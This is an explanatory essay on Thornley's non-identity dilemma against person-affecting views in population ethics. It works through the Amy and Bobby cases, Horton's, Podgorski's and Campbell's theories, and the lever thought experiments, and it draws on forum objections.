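# Thornley's non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views

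## Person-affecting views and the choice between Amy and Bobby

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist, or how many people will. Its best-known slogan comes from a 1973 article by Jan Narveson, who wrote that we favor making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Narveson reached this idea through utilitarianism, the theory that we should do what produces the most happiness. On Narveson's (1967) reading of the theory in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, only the effects of our acts on people matter morally, and people who never exist are not a special kind of people whom we might affect. Narveson later described the main point of these early papers as being that utilitarianism commits us to making people happy but not to making happy people.

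Philosophers call views in this family *person-affecting*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces them to an intuition that Derek Parfit put as "what is bad must be bad for someone".

Many people find the slogan intuitive, including Broome (2005), who calls this "the intuition of neutrality". A new person may bring joy to her family or make demands on other people's resources, and on this intuition those effects count, but the goodness of her own life does not. Broome also describes a couple who could have a child with a good life but stay childless because their own lives will go better that way. Few of us would think they act wrongly. We think they had no reason to have the child, rather than a reason that their own interests outweighed.

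But it is odd to be indifferent to more future lives, since they could contain the joy, knowledge, achievement and love that make our own lives worth having. In *Adding Happy People*, Pummer argues that we have reason to settle other planets and bring about trillions of happy lives, about as much reason as we would have to prevent trillions of miserable ones.

Elliott Thornley, who worked on population ethics at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, thinks these first intuitions favor neither side. Some philosophers find only one of them compelling, but they disagree about which one. We therefore have to rely on arguments, and Thornley thinks these count against every person-affecting view. In *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* (2024), he restates the second half of the slogan more precisely as the *Deontic Principle of Neutrality*: where all else is equal, we are "permitted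 but not required to create people who would enjoy good lives". Any view that implies this principle counts as person-affecting, whatever else it implies.

"All else equal" means that the choice affects only the people we might create and that no other moral consideration applies. Real parents are almost never in that position, so denying the principle does not imply that couples should have children. Thornley's doctoral thesis, *Papers in Population Ethics* (2023), offers a cleaner test. You can press a button that creates a flourishing society far away. Every member, from the first generation to the last, will have a wonderful life, and none of them will ever affect anyone outside. If you don't press the button, the society will never exist. According to the Deontic Principle of Neutrality, you may choose not to press it. Thornley thinks that choice would be wrong.

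The principle is one half of what philosophers call the *procreation asymmetry*. The other half is that creating a person who would have a bad life is wrong, all else equal. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, observes that many people find each half plausible. A popular explanation is that a person with a bad life can complain that we created her, whereas a person we never create doesn't exist to complain. Thornley's argument targets only the half about good lives, but it would apply equally to a view that was also neutral about miserable lives.

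The argument took shape over several texts. Thornley (2023), in *The procreation asymmetry, improvable-life avoidance and impairable-life acceptance*, an article in the journal *Analysis*, raised two problems for complaints-based theories by Joe Horton and Abelard Podgorski. The doctoral thesis, dated January 2023, has a chapter under the same title, and its introduction goes further and sketches a case against person-affecting views in general. The Global Priorities Institute issued the full argument as a working paper in March 2024. The abstract from that time has a trilemma for views that let us create the worse-off of two possible people, and a looser difficulty about successive choices for views that forbid it. A later abstract, which the institute now shows for *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, speaks of "a dilemma over trilemmas", because the second group of views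 now faces a trilemma as well. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers and their work, lists the paper as forthcoming in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*. (Thornley's 2025 article in that journal is a different paper, on another family of views.)

### The original non-identity problem

Thornley's argument grows out of an older one, which Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Both start from a choice like this, which Thornley calls *One-Shot Non-Identity*:

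| Option | Amy | Bobby |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1) | 1 | never exists |
| (2) | never exists | 100 |

The numbers are welfare levels, which measure how good a whole life is for the person living it. Lives above 0 are good and lives below 0 are bad, so Amy's life would be barely good and Bobby's would be wonderful. Creating nobody is not an option.

Johansson discusses a more everyday version. Wilma learns that if she conceives now, her child will have an incurable disease that leaves his life barely worth living. If she first takes a pill every day for two months, her child will be healthy and much happier. She finds the pill a bit too inconvenient and conceives right away. Most of us think Wilma does something wrong. But a child conceived two months later would come from a different egg and sperm, and so would be a different child. We can't say the sick child would have been better off had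 she waited, because he would not have existed. *Impure Non-Identity Problem* (Tomlin 2022) defines a *harm* as making someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, and an *impersonal loss* as bringing about a person with lower wellbeing than some other person who would otherwise have existed. By these definitions, Wilma causes an impersonal loss but harms nobody.

Some public policy choices have the same structure. Ten billion people will have wonderful lives if we preserve the environment, and a different ten billion will have mediocre lives if we destroy it.

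This is a problem for person-affecting views because their usual defence rests on two claims that together give the wrong answer about Amy and Bobby.

The *Person-Affecting Restriction*: one outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for some person.

*Existence Anticomparativism*: existing can't be better for a person than not existing.

Both claims are hard to deny. It seems that an outcome can't be better if there is nobody for whom it is better. And if existing were better for Bobby than not existing, then not existing would seemingly have to be worse for him, but if he never exists, there is no Bobby for it to be worse for. Both claims bear on how the outcome with Bobby compares to the outcome with Amy.

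1. The outcome with Bobby is not better for Bobby. That would take existence being better for him than non-existence, which Existence Anticomparativism excludes.
2. It is not better for Amy, who misses out on a life that would have been good, if only just.
3. It is not better for anyone else, since all else is equal.
4. So it is better for nobody, and by the Person-Affecting Restriction it is not better than the outcome with Amy.

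The size of the gap does no work in these steps. Put Bobby at a million and they go through just the same. And if the outcome with Bobby isn't better, it is hard to see what could oblige us to choose it, so it looks as though we may create Amy. (This last move needs some link between what is better and what we ought to do, which neither premise supplies. Thornley says only that the premises suggest the permission.)

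Existence Anticomparativism also has a stronger form, on which existing can be neither better nor worse for a person than not existing. In *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name EJT (2024), Thornley shows that the stronger form has a further bad result. Suppose we create someone whose life is miserable, and this isn't worse for anyone else. On the stronger form, it isn't worse for her either, so it isn't worse at all. A defender can avoid this result by accepting only the weaker form, but must then explain why existence can be worse for a person but never better. Accepting only the weaker form doesn't help with Amy and Bobby, since the four steps above use only that form.

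### What is better and what is permissible

A defender could simply accept step 4 and say that a world with Bobby is no better than a world with Amy. The forum post sets out an argument from Tomi Francis, then a colleague of Thornley's, that makes this costly. Adam already exists, and we can create either Eve or Steve:

| Outcome | Adam | Eve | Steve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | 99 | 100 | never exists |
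| E | 100 | 99 | never exists |
| F | 99 | never exists | 1 |

D and E are equally good, because the only difference is that Adam and Eve swap welfare levels, and neither matters more than the other. E is better than F because it is better for Adam and has Eve at 99 where F has Steve at 1. So D is better than F. Adam is at 99 in both D and F, so they differ only in that D has a very happy Eve where F has a barely happy Steve. Creating the happier person is therefore better after all.

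The first step is the most open to question. It is a simple instance of a principle that Francis calls Anonymity in *Anonymity and Non-Identity Cases*, which holds that two populations with the same pattern of wellbeing are equally good, regardless of who has which level of wellbeing. Francis grants that the principle is substantive and not obviously true. But here the same two people exist in both populations, so anyone who rejects even this instance has to say that it matters whether Adam or Eve gets the extra point.

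Francis also argues against the neutrality claim itself. A hundred people exist at welfare level 40, and we could add ten billion more. In outcome A, we add nobody. In B, we add the ten billion and everyone is at 41. In C, we add the ten billion at 100 and the original hundred stay at 40. B is better than A, since the hundred gain and the newcomers all have good lives. C is better than B, since a hundred people lose one point each while ten billion gain 59. So C is better than A, even though the only difference is that C has ten billion extra happy people.

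A defender can reply that B is better than A only when C is unavailable. When C is available, choosing B harms the ten billion by leaving them worse off than they could have been. Thornley finds this reply weak, because the harm is merely technical. If I could give a stranger £0, £10 or £11 and I give £10, I "harm" the stranger in the same sense, but that shouldn't worry me.

All of this concerns what is better and worse, which philosophers call *axiology*. Claims about what we may or must do are *deontic*, and they may not follow from axiological claims, because perhaps morality doesn't always require us to do what is best. A defender who finds Francis persuasive can therefore concede that the outcome with Bobby is better but still hold that we may create Amy, or concede that adding happy people is good but still hold that we never have to do it.

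That is why Thornley argues about permissibility. An argument confined to axiology would still let person-affecting theorists fall back on the deontic claim. An argument against the deontic claim removes that option and also counts against the axiological views, because if adding happy people were neutral, we would expect not to be required to add them.

### Narrow and wide views

Person-affecting views divide into two kinds over what we may do in One-Shot Non-Identity. On a *narrow* view, we may create either Amy at 1 or Bobby at 100. On a *wide* view, only option (2), creating Bobby, is permissible. Both kinds agree that we need not create Bobby if the alternative is creating nobody. Roughly, the wide view is that we need not have a child, but if we are going to have one or the other, it should be the happier one.

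(A view could in principle forbid both options, or permit only Amy. Neither verdict has much going for it.)

Thornley lists David Heyd, David Boonin, Horton and Podgorski among those who accept the narrow verdict. Horton and Podgorski have each built the procreation asymmetry into a complete narrow theory. Caspar Hare, Christopher Meacham, Johann Frick and Parfit (in work from 2017) defend the wide verdict. In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Meacham tries to meet a challenge from *Reasons and Persons* to find an account that solves the non-identity problem and also avoids several other notorious results. These include the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of wonderful lives there is a better one made up entirely of lives barely worth living.

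The non-identity problem was supposed to count against person-affecting views because they permit creating Amy, which was assumed to be wrong. Thornley thinks this no longer settles the matter, because a growing number of philosophers now accept that creating Amy is permissible, and others have constructed person-affecting views on which it isn't. Most other objections in the literature depend on the details of particular theories, so a new variant escapes them. Thornley instead sorts person-affecting views by their verdict in this one case and argues against each group separately, so the argument is meant to cover even theories that nobody has proposed yet.

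One commenter on the forum objected that Amy and Bobby are hypothetical, and that naming them treats them as if they already had identities. The commenter described the choice as one between creating *a* person at welfare level 1 and creating *a* person at 100. Thornley replied by restating the choice without names. You can combine one pair of gametes, which will result in a person at 1, or a different pair, which will result in a person at 100. This leaves the choice and the disagreement between narrow and wide views unchanged.

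Fischer (2025), in *Couldn't Be Happier*, questions the intuition that we ought to prefer Bobby at all. Relying on this intuition means comparing future people only by their wellbeing. Fischer worries that this amounts to valuing them only for the wellbeing each would enjoy, which does not fit with valuing people for their own sake. It isn't clear that the comparison implies this. A doctor who can save only one of two patients may pick the one with more good years ahead without thinking that nothing else about them matters. If Fischer is right, though, defenders of wide views lose a main reason for preferring them to narrow ones, and defenders of narrow views can accept their own verdict about Amy with less discomfort. They would still face Thornley's case against narrow views, which grants them that verdict and then adds a third option.

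## Adding a third option: the case against narrow views

The third option is to create both Amy and Bobby. Thornley first used such cases in the *Analysis* article, against Joe Horton's and Abelard Podgorski's complaints-based theories. To cover choices with more than two options, each theory needs rules about which complaints count, and those rules have odd results.

### Horton: a good life that could have been better

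Horton calls his theory *Avoid Reasonable Objections*. An act is permissible if nobody can reasonably object to it. You can reasonably object to an act if you exist after it, you did not consent to it, and some alternative meets four conditions:

1. The alternative would have been better for you.
2. It would have given a greater total of welfare to the people who exist after the act. (Anyone who would not have existed counts as getting 0.)
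3. The people who would have existed under the alternative would have had more welfare in total than the people who exist after the act.
4. Nobody could have reasonably objected to the alternative.

The third condition follows a clarification that Horton gave Thornley privately. On the most natural reading of the published wording, the theory permits us to create any number of people with awful lives for no gain. Horton also adds a clause to the fourth condition to handle circular cases, but Thornley says this clause plays no role here.

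Now suppose we have these options:

| Option | Amy | Bobby |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1) | 1 | never exists |
| (2) | 49 | 49 |
| (3) | never exists | 100 |

Nobody can object to (3), because Bobby can't do better than 100. Bobby can object to (2), since (3) is better for him and has a total of 100 rather than 98. So (2) is wrong. Amy gets 49 in (2), but she can't cite (2) to object to (1), because Bobby can object to (2). No other alternative is better for her, so (1) is permissible.

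On Horton's theory, we may create Amy alone with a barely good life, but we may not create Amy and Bobby together with much better lives. In the thesis, Thornley also supposes that Amy's life in (1) is just like her life in (2), except that it ends with enough torture to bring it down from 49 to 1.

The verdict depends on a small difference in totals. If Amy and Bobby each get two more points in (2), for 51 each, their total is 102. Bobby's objection then fails and Amy can cite (2) against (1), so (2) is permissible and (1) is wrong. The problem also arises with other numbers. Suppose Amy is at any level *x* of at least 0 in (1), both people are at any higher level *y* in (2), and Bobby is at 2*y* + 1 in (3). However large *y* is, Horton's theory permits (1) and forbids (2).

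This violates a principle Thornley calls *Weak Normative Dominance Addition*. Suppose nobody in option A has a bad life. Suppose also that in option B, all of those people are better off, there may be extra people, and everyone is equally well off. Then if A is permissible, so is B.

Horton offers a partial defence. Suppose we can create nobody, create Amy at 1, or create Amy at 100. If the procreation asymmetry is correct, we may create nobody. But it would be wrong to create Amy at 1 when we could create her at 100. So an option can be wrong even though it isn't worse for anyone than some permissible option. Thornley suggests a version closer to the disputed case, which replaces 1 with 99. Creating Amy at 99 might still seem slightly wrong.

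I don't think the parallel is close enough. A defender of Thornley might say, "Amy exists either way, and I could have given her 48 more points."

Nobody in Horton's example has a similar complaint, because nobody who exists under the permissible option gains anything from the forbidden one. Thornley's own answer is that Horton has at most refuted one general principle. The judgment about Amy and Bobby could be correct without it.

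### Podgorski: a life that could have been worse

Podgorski's theory compares options two at a time:

- Someone who exists in both options has a complaint against the one that is worse for her. Its strength is the difference in her welfare.
- Someone who exists in only one option has a complaint against it only if her life there is bad.
- If her life there is good, she instead provides an *answer* to other people's complaints against that option. Its strength is her welfare level.

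The unanswered complaints are the complaints minus the answers, or zero if the answers exceed the complaints. One option *defeats* another if it has a smaller amount of unanswered complaints. It *covers* the other if it defeats both that option and everything that option defeats. We may choose any option that no other option covers.

The *Analysis* article applies these rules to a second case:

| Option | Amy | Bobby |
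| --- | --- | --- |
| (1) | 100 | never exists |
| (2) | 0 | 2 |
| (3) | never exists | 1 |

When only (1) and (2) are available, Amy has a complaint of 100 against (2), and Bobby provides an answer of 2, which leaves 98 unanswered. No one has a complaint against (1), so (1) defeats and covers (2). Only (1) is permissible, which seems right.

Once (3) is added, the theory permits (2). Bobby has a complaint of 1 against (3), because he gets 2 in (2), and nobody provides an answer, so (2) defeats (3). But (1) and (3) have nobody in common and contain no bad lives, so neither defeats the other. Therefore (1) no longer covers (2), because (2) defeats (3) and (1) doesn't.

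So we may bring Amy down from 100 to 0 to create Bobby at 2, but only because we could have created Bobby at 1. Podgorski calls cases with this structure tricky. Thornley thinks the verdict is very hard to accept, especially for someone who takes complaints seriously. According to the thesis, in a similar case the theory is more permissive about making people worse off to create extra people than even total utilitarianism, which tells us to maximize the sum of welfare.

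### Expanded Non-Identity

A new narrow theory might avoid both of these results. To cover every narrow view, Thornley adds a third option to the original choice between Amy and Bobby and calls the result *Expanded Non-Identity*:

| Option | Amy | Bobby |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1) | 1 | never exists |
| (2) | never exists | 100 |
| (3) | 10 | 10 |

In the thesis, Amy and Bobby each got 2 in the third option. If they each get 10 instead, choosing (1) leaves Amy nine points worse off rather than one.

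If a narrow view still permits (1), it implies *Permissible to Choose Dominated Options*. Option (3) is better for Amy, the only person in (1), and it gives Bobby a good life with no inequality between them. It is hard to see what could justify leaving Amy at 1. Thornley called this result improvable-life avoidance in the thesis.

If the view permits (3), it implies *Permissible to Prioritise Creating Mediocre Lives*. We may lower Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 in order to create Amy with welfare 10. We can make this look worse by raising Bobby's welfare in (2) as high as we like. The thesis called this result impairable-life acceptance.

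The remaining possibility is that the view forbids both (1) and (3). It then implies *Losers Can Dislodge Winners*, because adding (3) makes (1) wrong, even though (1) was permissible before and (3) is itself wrong. Thornley takes such a view to permit only (2). But a view that forbids all three options has the same implication, so allowing moral dilemmas doesn't avoid it.

The thesis draws out some consequences of this third result. You would have to find out whether (3) is available before you could know whether you may create Amy, even though you already know that (3) would be wrong. Someone who wanted to stop you from creating Amy could make it wrong just by giving you an extra option. Suppose also that you choose by moving a lever, and that moving it left rules out (3) but leaves (1) and (2) open. Creating Amy is then wrong at the start but becomes permissible once you move the lever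 left.

### Three theories, three results

We can see each of these results by applying a published theory to Expanded Non-Identity.

On Horton's theory, nobody can object to (2). Bobby can object to (3), because (2) gives him 100 instead of 10 and has a total of 100 instead of 20. Amy is better off in (3) than in (1), but she can't cite (3) to object to (1), because Bobby can object to (3). So the theory permits (1) and (2).

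On Podgorski's theory, Amy has an unanswered complaint of 9 against (1) relative to (3), so (3) defeats (1). Bobby has a complaint of 90 against (3) relative to (2), and Amy provides an answer of 10. That leaves 80, so (2) defeats (3). Neither (1) nor (2) defeats the other. So (3) covers (1), but (2) doesn't cover (3), because (3) defeats (1) and (2) doesn't. The theory therefore permits (2) and (3). Without (1), it would forbid (3), so adding (1), which is itself wrong, makes (3) permissible.

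For the last result we can use a simpler theory, which *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm* (Campbell 2026) calls *Minimize Total Harm*. An option is permissible if no alternative does less total harm. The harm to a person here is the gap between her welfare and the highest welfare she could have had. Amy suffers 9 units of harm in (1), nobody suffers any in (2), and Bobby suffers 90 in (3), so only (2) is permissible. When (1) and (2) are the only options, neither harms anyone, so both are permissible.

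| Theory | Permits | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horton's | (1) and (2) | Permissible to Choose Dominated Options |
| Podgorski's | (2) and (3) | Permissible to Prioritise Creating Mediocre Lives |
| Minimize Total Harm | (2) only | Losers Can Dislodge Winners |

Michael McDermott, in *Harms and objections* (2019), rejects Minimize Total Harm because it implies that creating happy people is wrong whenever we could have made some of them happier at the expense of others. McDermott proposes instead that you can object to an option only if the alternative that is better for you also does less total harm. Amy can't use (3) to object to (1), since (3) does 90 units of harm and (1) does only 9. So McDermott's theory permits (1) and (2), as Horton's does.

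### The pies and the gametes

The forum post by EJT illustrates what is strange about Losers Can Dislodge Winners with an anecdote about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. Offered apple or blueberry pie, Morgenbesser orders apple. The waiter returns to say there is also cherry, and Morgenbesser replies, "In that case, I'll have the blueberry." Thornley thinks the moral version is even stranger, because the waiter could make it wrong to choose (1) just by offering (3), an option that would also be wrong to choose.

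The forum commenter MichaelStJules thinks the analogy is misleading. We find Morgenbesser's order odd because we can't think of a reason for it, whereas someone with a narrow view has a reason to reconsider. MichaelStJules adds that the waiter is revealing information about which options are permissible. New information often forces us to change our minds, and that isn't implausible.

The point about reasons has some force. Amy has no complaint about (1) until (3) becomes available, when she can complain that she could have had 10. Nothing like this happens in the pie case. But her complaint is a reason to choose (3). If we must choose (2) instead, we deal with her complaint by never creating her, which doesn't help her. Campbell discusses a similar problem, which Horton calls a "backfiring objection".

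The point about information is weaker. When the waiter offers (3), we learn that (3) is available but nothing new about Amy's life in (1) or Bobby's life in (2), and the dispute is about whether the availability of (3) should matter. MichaelStJules does draw a practical lesson from the case, which is that if you are indifferent between (1) and (2), you might choose (2) in case something like (3) turns up later.

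The commenter who objected that Amy and Bobby are only hypothetical also thought that the third option added nothing to the problem. In the discussion of *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, Thornley extends his gamete version to include that option. We can combine one pair of gametes, the other pair, or both pairs, and combining both creates two people with welfare 10. The person from the first pair still has welfare 1 in one case and 10 in another, so all three results still hold without the names. The commenter also thinks that if exactly one person will exist, it is better for that person to have higher welfare, which sounds more like a wide view than a defence of a narrow one.

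### Campbell's impossibility result

Campbell argues against what he calls *harm-avoidance theories*, which include Horton's, Podgorski's and McDermott's. These theories all accept *Harmless Permission*, the claim that an option is permissible if it harms nobody. An option harms you if you would have been better off under an alternative, or if it gives you a bad life when you need not have existed. These theories may add that it is wrong to create the worse-off of two possible people, so some wide views are also harm-avoidance theories.

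Campbell says that Horton's theory escapes the problem of improvable-life avoidance and Thornley says that it doesn't, but they use the name for different things. Campbell's principle rules out only a *requirement* to leave someone uncreated because her good life could have been better. In the case with Amy and Bobby at 49, Horton's theory forbids creating them both, but it doesn't require us to create Amy alone, since we may also create Bobby at 100. It therefore satisfies Campbell's principle. Thornley objects to permitting Amy at 1 while forbidding both at 49. Campbell acknowledges that Horton's theory implies this, but thinks permitting a dominated option is less troubling than requiring one.

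Campbell's own objection uses a case in which Ella will exist whatever we do:

| Option | Ella | Fred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1) | −9 | never exists |
| (2) | 1 | 1 |
| (3) | −10 | 1000 |

On Horton's theory, Ella can't reasonably object to (3), because its total of 990 is far higher than the total in either alternative. Fred can therefore cite (3) to object to (2). That stops Ella from citing (2) to object to (1), so (1) is permissible. We may choose an outcome in which only Ella exists and her life is bad, even though we could have given both people good lives. McDermott's theory has the same result. Minimize Total Harm goes further and requires (1), because it does 10 units of harm, compared with 999 in (2) and 11 in (3).

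Could a better harm-avoidance theory avoid this? Campbell proves that none can satisfy all four of these principles:

- *Non-Sadistic Dominance Addition*: we may not choose an option in which everyone has a bad life if another option would make all of them better off, add more people, and give everyone equally good lives.
- *Less-Improvable Life Acceptance*: suppose we need not choose an option that is worse for someone when there is only one alternative, and that alternative harms nobody else. Adding further options can't make the worse option required, so long as the alternative still harms nobody else.
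- *Limit Permissible Harm*: a permissible option can't harm unlimitedly more people than the alternatives, and each of them by unlimitedly more.
- *No Dilemmas*: at least one option is permissible.

We can see the conflict if we replace Fred with a very large number of people, each at welfare level 1 in (2) and at a very high level in (3).

1. If (1) and (3) are the only options, (1) harms nobody. By Harmless Permission it is permissible, so we need not choose (3).
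2. By Less-Improvable Life Acceptance, we still need not choose (3) when (2) is available.
3. By No Dilemmas, something is permissible. It can't be (3) alone, or we would have to choose it. So (1) or (2) is permissible.
4. Non-Sadistic Dominance Addition rules out (1), and Limit Permissible Harm rules out (2).

(Campbell's formal statement of Limit Permissible Harm lets the limits vary with the set of options. In a case with three options, we could then always set them high enough to rule out nothing. The proof needs limits that stay the same from case to case.)

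Podgorski's theory violates Limit Permissible Harm. Under its rules, (2) stays permissible however many people are in Fred's position, because (2) defeats (1) and (3) does not. Campbell considers this the least bad way out and discusses a possible rationale, that preventing harm to people who will exist anyway always takes priority over giving still better lives to people who will have good lives if we create them. But suppose Josie will exist anyway, and we can leave her at 100 and create nobody, put her at 101 and create many people at 1, or create those people and put everyone at 99. The priority rule requires us to choose 101 for Josie and 1 for everyone else, which seems badly wrong.

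Unlike Thornley's trilemma, Campbell's proof doesn't depend on a choice between different possible people, so a theory can't escape it by requiring us to create Bobby rather than Amy. Campbell also thinks the proof threatens the procreation asymmetry itself. The proof uses Harmless Permission only to show that we need not move Ella from −9 to −10 in order to create happy people. Someone who rejects Harmless Permission but accepts this conclusion faces the same conflict. And if we need not create happy people even when doing so makes nobody worse off, it is hard to see how we could be required to create them when doing so makes Ella worse off.

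## Choosing twice: the case against wide views

Wide views avoid the trilemma in Expanded Non-Identity. They already forbid creating Amy in One-Shot Non-Identity, so adding a third option doesn't turn a permissible act into a wrong one. The forum post by EJT raises a different problem for them, which appears when we make two choices in a row. It starts from two simple cases:

| Case | Option (1) | Option (2) |
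| --- | --- | --- |
| *Just Amy* | create Amy at 1 | create nobody |
| *Just Bobby* | create Bobby at 100 | create nobody |

Every person-affecting view permits both options in Just Amy and both options in Just Bobby, because both lives are good and all else is equal. In *Two-Shot Non-Identity*, we face Just Amy, lock in our decision, and then face Just Bobby. Suppose we create Amy and later decline to create Bobby. Amy then exists at 1 and Bobby never exists, which is the same outcome as creating Amy in *One-Shot Non-Identity*. Wide views forbid producing this outcome in one step, which raises the question of whether we may produce it in two.

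### Two levers

Suppose two levers determine who will exist. If we leave the left lever up, Amy never exists, and if we pull it down, we create her at 1. If we leave the right lever up, we create Bobby at 100, and if we pull it down, he never exists.

| Left lever | Right lever | Who exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| up | up | only Bobby |
| down | up | Amy and Bobby |
| up | down | nobody |
| down | down | only Amy |

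When we decide about the left lever first, *permissive* wide views let us pull it and then pull the right one. Now suppose someone lashes the levers together, so that we can only pull both or neither. This is One-Shot Non-Identity, where every wide view forbids pulling both. The levers would end up in the same positions as before, with the same effects on Amy and Bobby, but the verdict is different. In the thesis, Thornley borrows Caspar Hare's remark, made in another context, that this sort of difference is "too delicate a thing to support so much moral weight".

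Permissive views also lose much of what made wide views attractive. Wide views were meant to condemn a parent who has a worse-off child now rather than a better-off child later. Thornley points out that this parent's situation is closer to Just Amy followed by Just Bobby than to a single choice. Having the first child doesn't usually prevent the parent from having the second, so a permissive view lets the parent have the worse-off child and stop there. The view can still condemn Wilma, who wouldn't take a pill for two months before conceiving, because getting pregnant now rules out conceiving a different child in two months, as if her levers were lashed together. The view is more lenient toward someone who could wait ten years, even if the two possible children would have the same lives as Wilma's.

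The thesis also applies the point to the earlier choice between ten billion wonderful lives and a different ten billion mediocre ones. Any reasonable wide view forbids us to destroy the environment by pulling a single lever. Now replace that lever with two:

- If we leave the left lever alone, we preserve the environment. If we pull it, we activate the right lever.
- If we then leave the right lever alone, we sterilize everyone now alive, with their full consent and no loss to their quality of life, so there are no future people. If we pull it, people stay fertile but we destroy the environment, and the ten billion mediocre lives follow.

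A permissive view lets us pull the left lever, because we need not create the people with wonderful lives. It then lets us pull the right lever, because we may create people whose lives are mediocre but good. The view therefore permits us to destroy the environment in two steps, even though it forbids us to do so in one.

The philosopher Olle Risberg suggested to Thornley a defence of wide views. Lashing the levers together stops us from pulling them separately, but it also removes the options of creating both people and creating neither (the two middle rows of the lever table). Perhaps creating only Amy is permissible when we have those options and wrong when we don't.

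Thornley replies with a case in which we have four buttons, one for each row of the table. Since all four outcomes are available, Risberg's explanation implies that we may press the button that creates only Amy. This doesn't contradict Thornley's definition of a wide view, which concerns only the choice between Amy and Bobby, but he thinks it contradicts the spirit of such views. That seems right, because if you think it is wrong to create Amy at 1 instead of Bobby at 100, you are unlikely to change your mind on learning that you could also have created both. A wide view could forbid the Amy button for some other reason, as the commenter MichaelStJules first suggested. But then the extra options can't explain why we may pull separate levers, since the buttons offer those options too. MichaelStJules later accepted Thornley's answer.

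### The friend who asks for advice

*Restrictive* wide views never permit us to create the worse-off person and later decline to create the better-off one. Perhaps the first choice makes the second wrong, or perhaps each choice is permissible but the sequence is not. Either way, what we did in the past now matters, instead of whether someone has lashed the levers together.

Suppose a friend who is thinking of having a child asks you for moral advice. You would normally ask how good the child's life is likely to be and how the child would affect other people. Thornley says that on a restrictive view, you also have to ask about your friend's past decisions. If your friend once had a child with a worse life than this child would have, they must have this child to avoid wrongdoing. If they once declined to have a child with a better life than this child would have, they must not have this child.

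The prohibition is harder to accept than the requirement, because this child's life could be wonderful. The same problem arises in the environment case. Once we have pulled the left lever, we can no longer preserve the environment, and we have to choose between ten billion mediocre but good lives and no future people. A restrictive view then requires sterilization, because we gave up the chance to create happier people.

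### Foresight and intention

*Intermediate* wide views are sometimes permissive and sometimes restrictive. On one version, creating Amy and later declining to create Bobby is wrong only if you foresaw, when you created Amy, that you would be able to create Bobby. On another, it is wrong only if you already intended to decline.

The commenter who objected that Amy and Bobby are hypothetical gave an example that supports the first version. A man has two batches of sperm, each enough for one child. A child from the first batch will be blind in one eye, and a child from the second will have normal sight. If he wants only one child and has both batches, using the first seems wrong. But suppose he thinks the lab has lost the second batch, has a child from the first, and then hears that the lab has found the second. He may decide that one child is enough. The commenter calls this bad luck and sees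 no contradiction in it.

This verdict is plausible for surprises, but Thornley's answer concerns choices that we foresee. Suppose you can create a person at wellbeing level 101 now, and you know that many decades later you will be able to create a different person at 100. You decline the first opportunity. If permissibility depends on foresight, you are then not permitted to create the person at 100, even though all else is equal and her life would be wonderful.

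Thornley also doubts that intentions ever affect whether an act is permissible, as opposed to whether we should blame the person who does it. In the thesis, Thornley adds that what you foresee or intend makes no difference to Amy or Bobby. Another worry is that these views give people a reason to stay ignorant. If you avoid finding out whether you could have a happier child later, you keep more of your later options permissible. A defender could add a rule against this, but it would only increase our preoccupation with "the motions of our own minds and hands".

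Lukas Gloor, another commenter on EJT's post, defends an intermediate view on different grounds. Gloor argues that if you create only Amy when you could easily have done otherwise, you show that you haven't given even minimal consideration to the interests of possible people. Gloor imagines Amy and Bobby not knowing which of them would get 1 and which would get 100. They might ask you to create nobody, both of them, or only whoever would get 100, but they would never ask you to create only whoever would get 1.

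Effort matters on Gloor's view. Suppose a 20-year-old can have a child at 1 now, or wait fifteen years for a technology that guarantees a child at 100. Waiting would be commendable but not obligatory. This is a sensible way to think about real parents, but pulling a lever takes no effort, so only Gloor's point about consideration applies to the lever cases. That point seems more relevant to whether to blame someone than to what they may do.

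### The proof

Thornley argues that every intermediate view makes permissibility depend on lashing, past choices, or both. His proof assumes that some wide view is true and that permissibility depends on neither.

1. When someone has lashed the levers together, we face One-Shot Non-Identity. By the wide view, it is wrong to pull both.
2. Permissibility doesn't depend on lashing. So it is also wrong to pull both when the levers are separate.
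3. So if we have already pulled the left lever, it is wrong to pull the right one.
4. Permissibility doesn't depend on past choices. So it is wrong to pull the right lever even if we never pulled the left one.
5. To pull the right lever is to decline to create Bobby. So we are required to create Bobby.

But wide views are person-affecting views, so they imply that we are not required to create Bobby. We therefore have to give up one of the three assumptions.

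Step 3 is open to doubt, because if it is wrong to do two things, it doesn't follow that the second is wrong. A defender could say that only the sequence is wrong and each pull is permissible, or that the first pull is wrong if we will go on to make the second. On either account, pulling both levers involves wrongdoing whether or not they are lashed together, and the permissibility of the second pull doesn't depend on the past. So the proof, as it stands, doesn't rule out either account.

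Both accounts have their own problems, though. On the first, your friend could act wrongly over a lifetime without ever doing anything that was wrong at the time, and it is unclear what you should advise them to do. On the second, whether you may create Amy depends on what you will later do about Bobby, but your later choice about Bobby makes no more difference to Amy than your past choices do.

### Binding yourself in advance

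MichaelStJules develops something like the second account, using a puzzle called Parfit's hitchhiker. You are dying in a desert, and a selfish driver offers to take you to town if you will pay $100 when you get there. You are selfish too, so you will have no reason to pay once you reach town. The driver, who is very good at reading faces, sees this and leaves you behind. You would do better if you could bind yourself to paying. In the same way, MichaelStJules thinks, you should bind yourself to creating Bobby before you create Amy. If you create Amy without doing so, your mistake is in the past, and you are now free to create Bobby or not.

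Thornley asks why you would be morally required to bind yourself. The hitchhiker should do so because it is best for the hitchhiker. Binding yourself to create Bobby isn't better for Amy. If it is better for Bobby, that seems to be because existing is better for him than not existing. But then it is hard to deny that we should create him in Just Bobby.

In reply to Thornley's question, MichaelStJules says the reason need not come from what is better for Amy or for Bobby, and sketches an argument based on work by Johann Frick. It is better to make a promise you will keep than one you will break, but that gives you no reason to make promises. If creating people is analogous, it could be better to create a person whose life will go very well than one whose life will go less well, even if creating someone is no better than creating no one.

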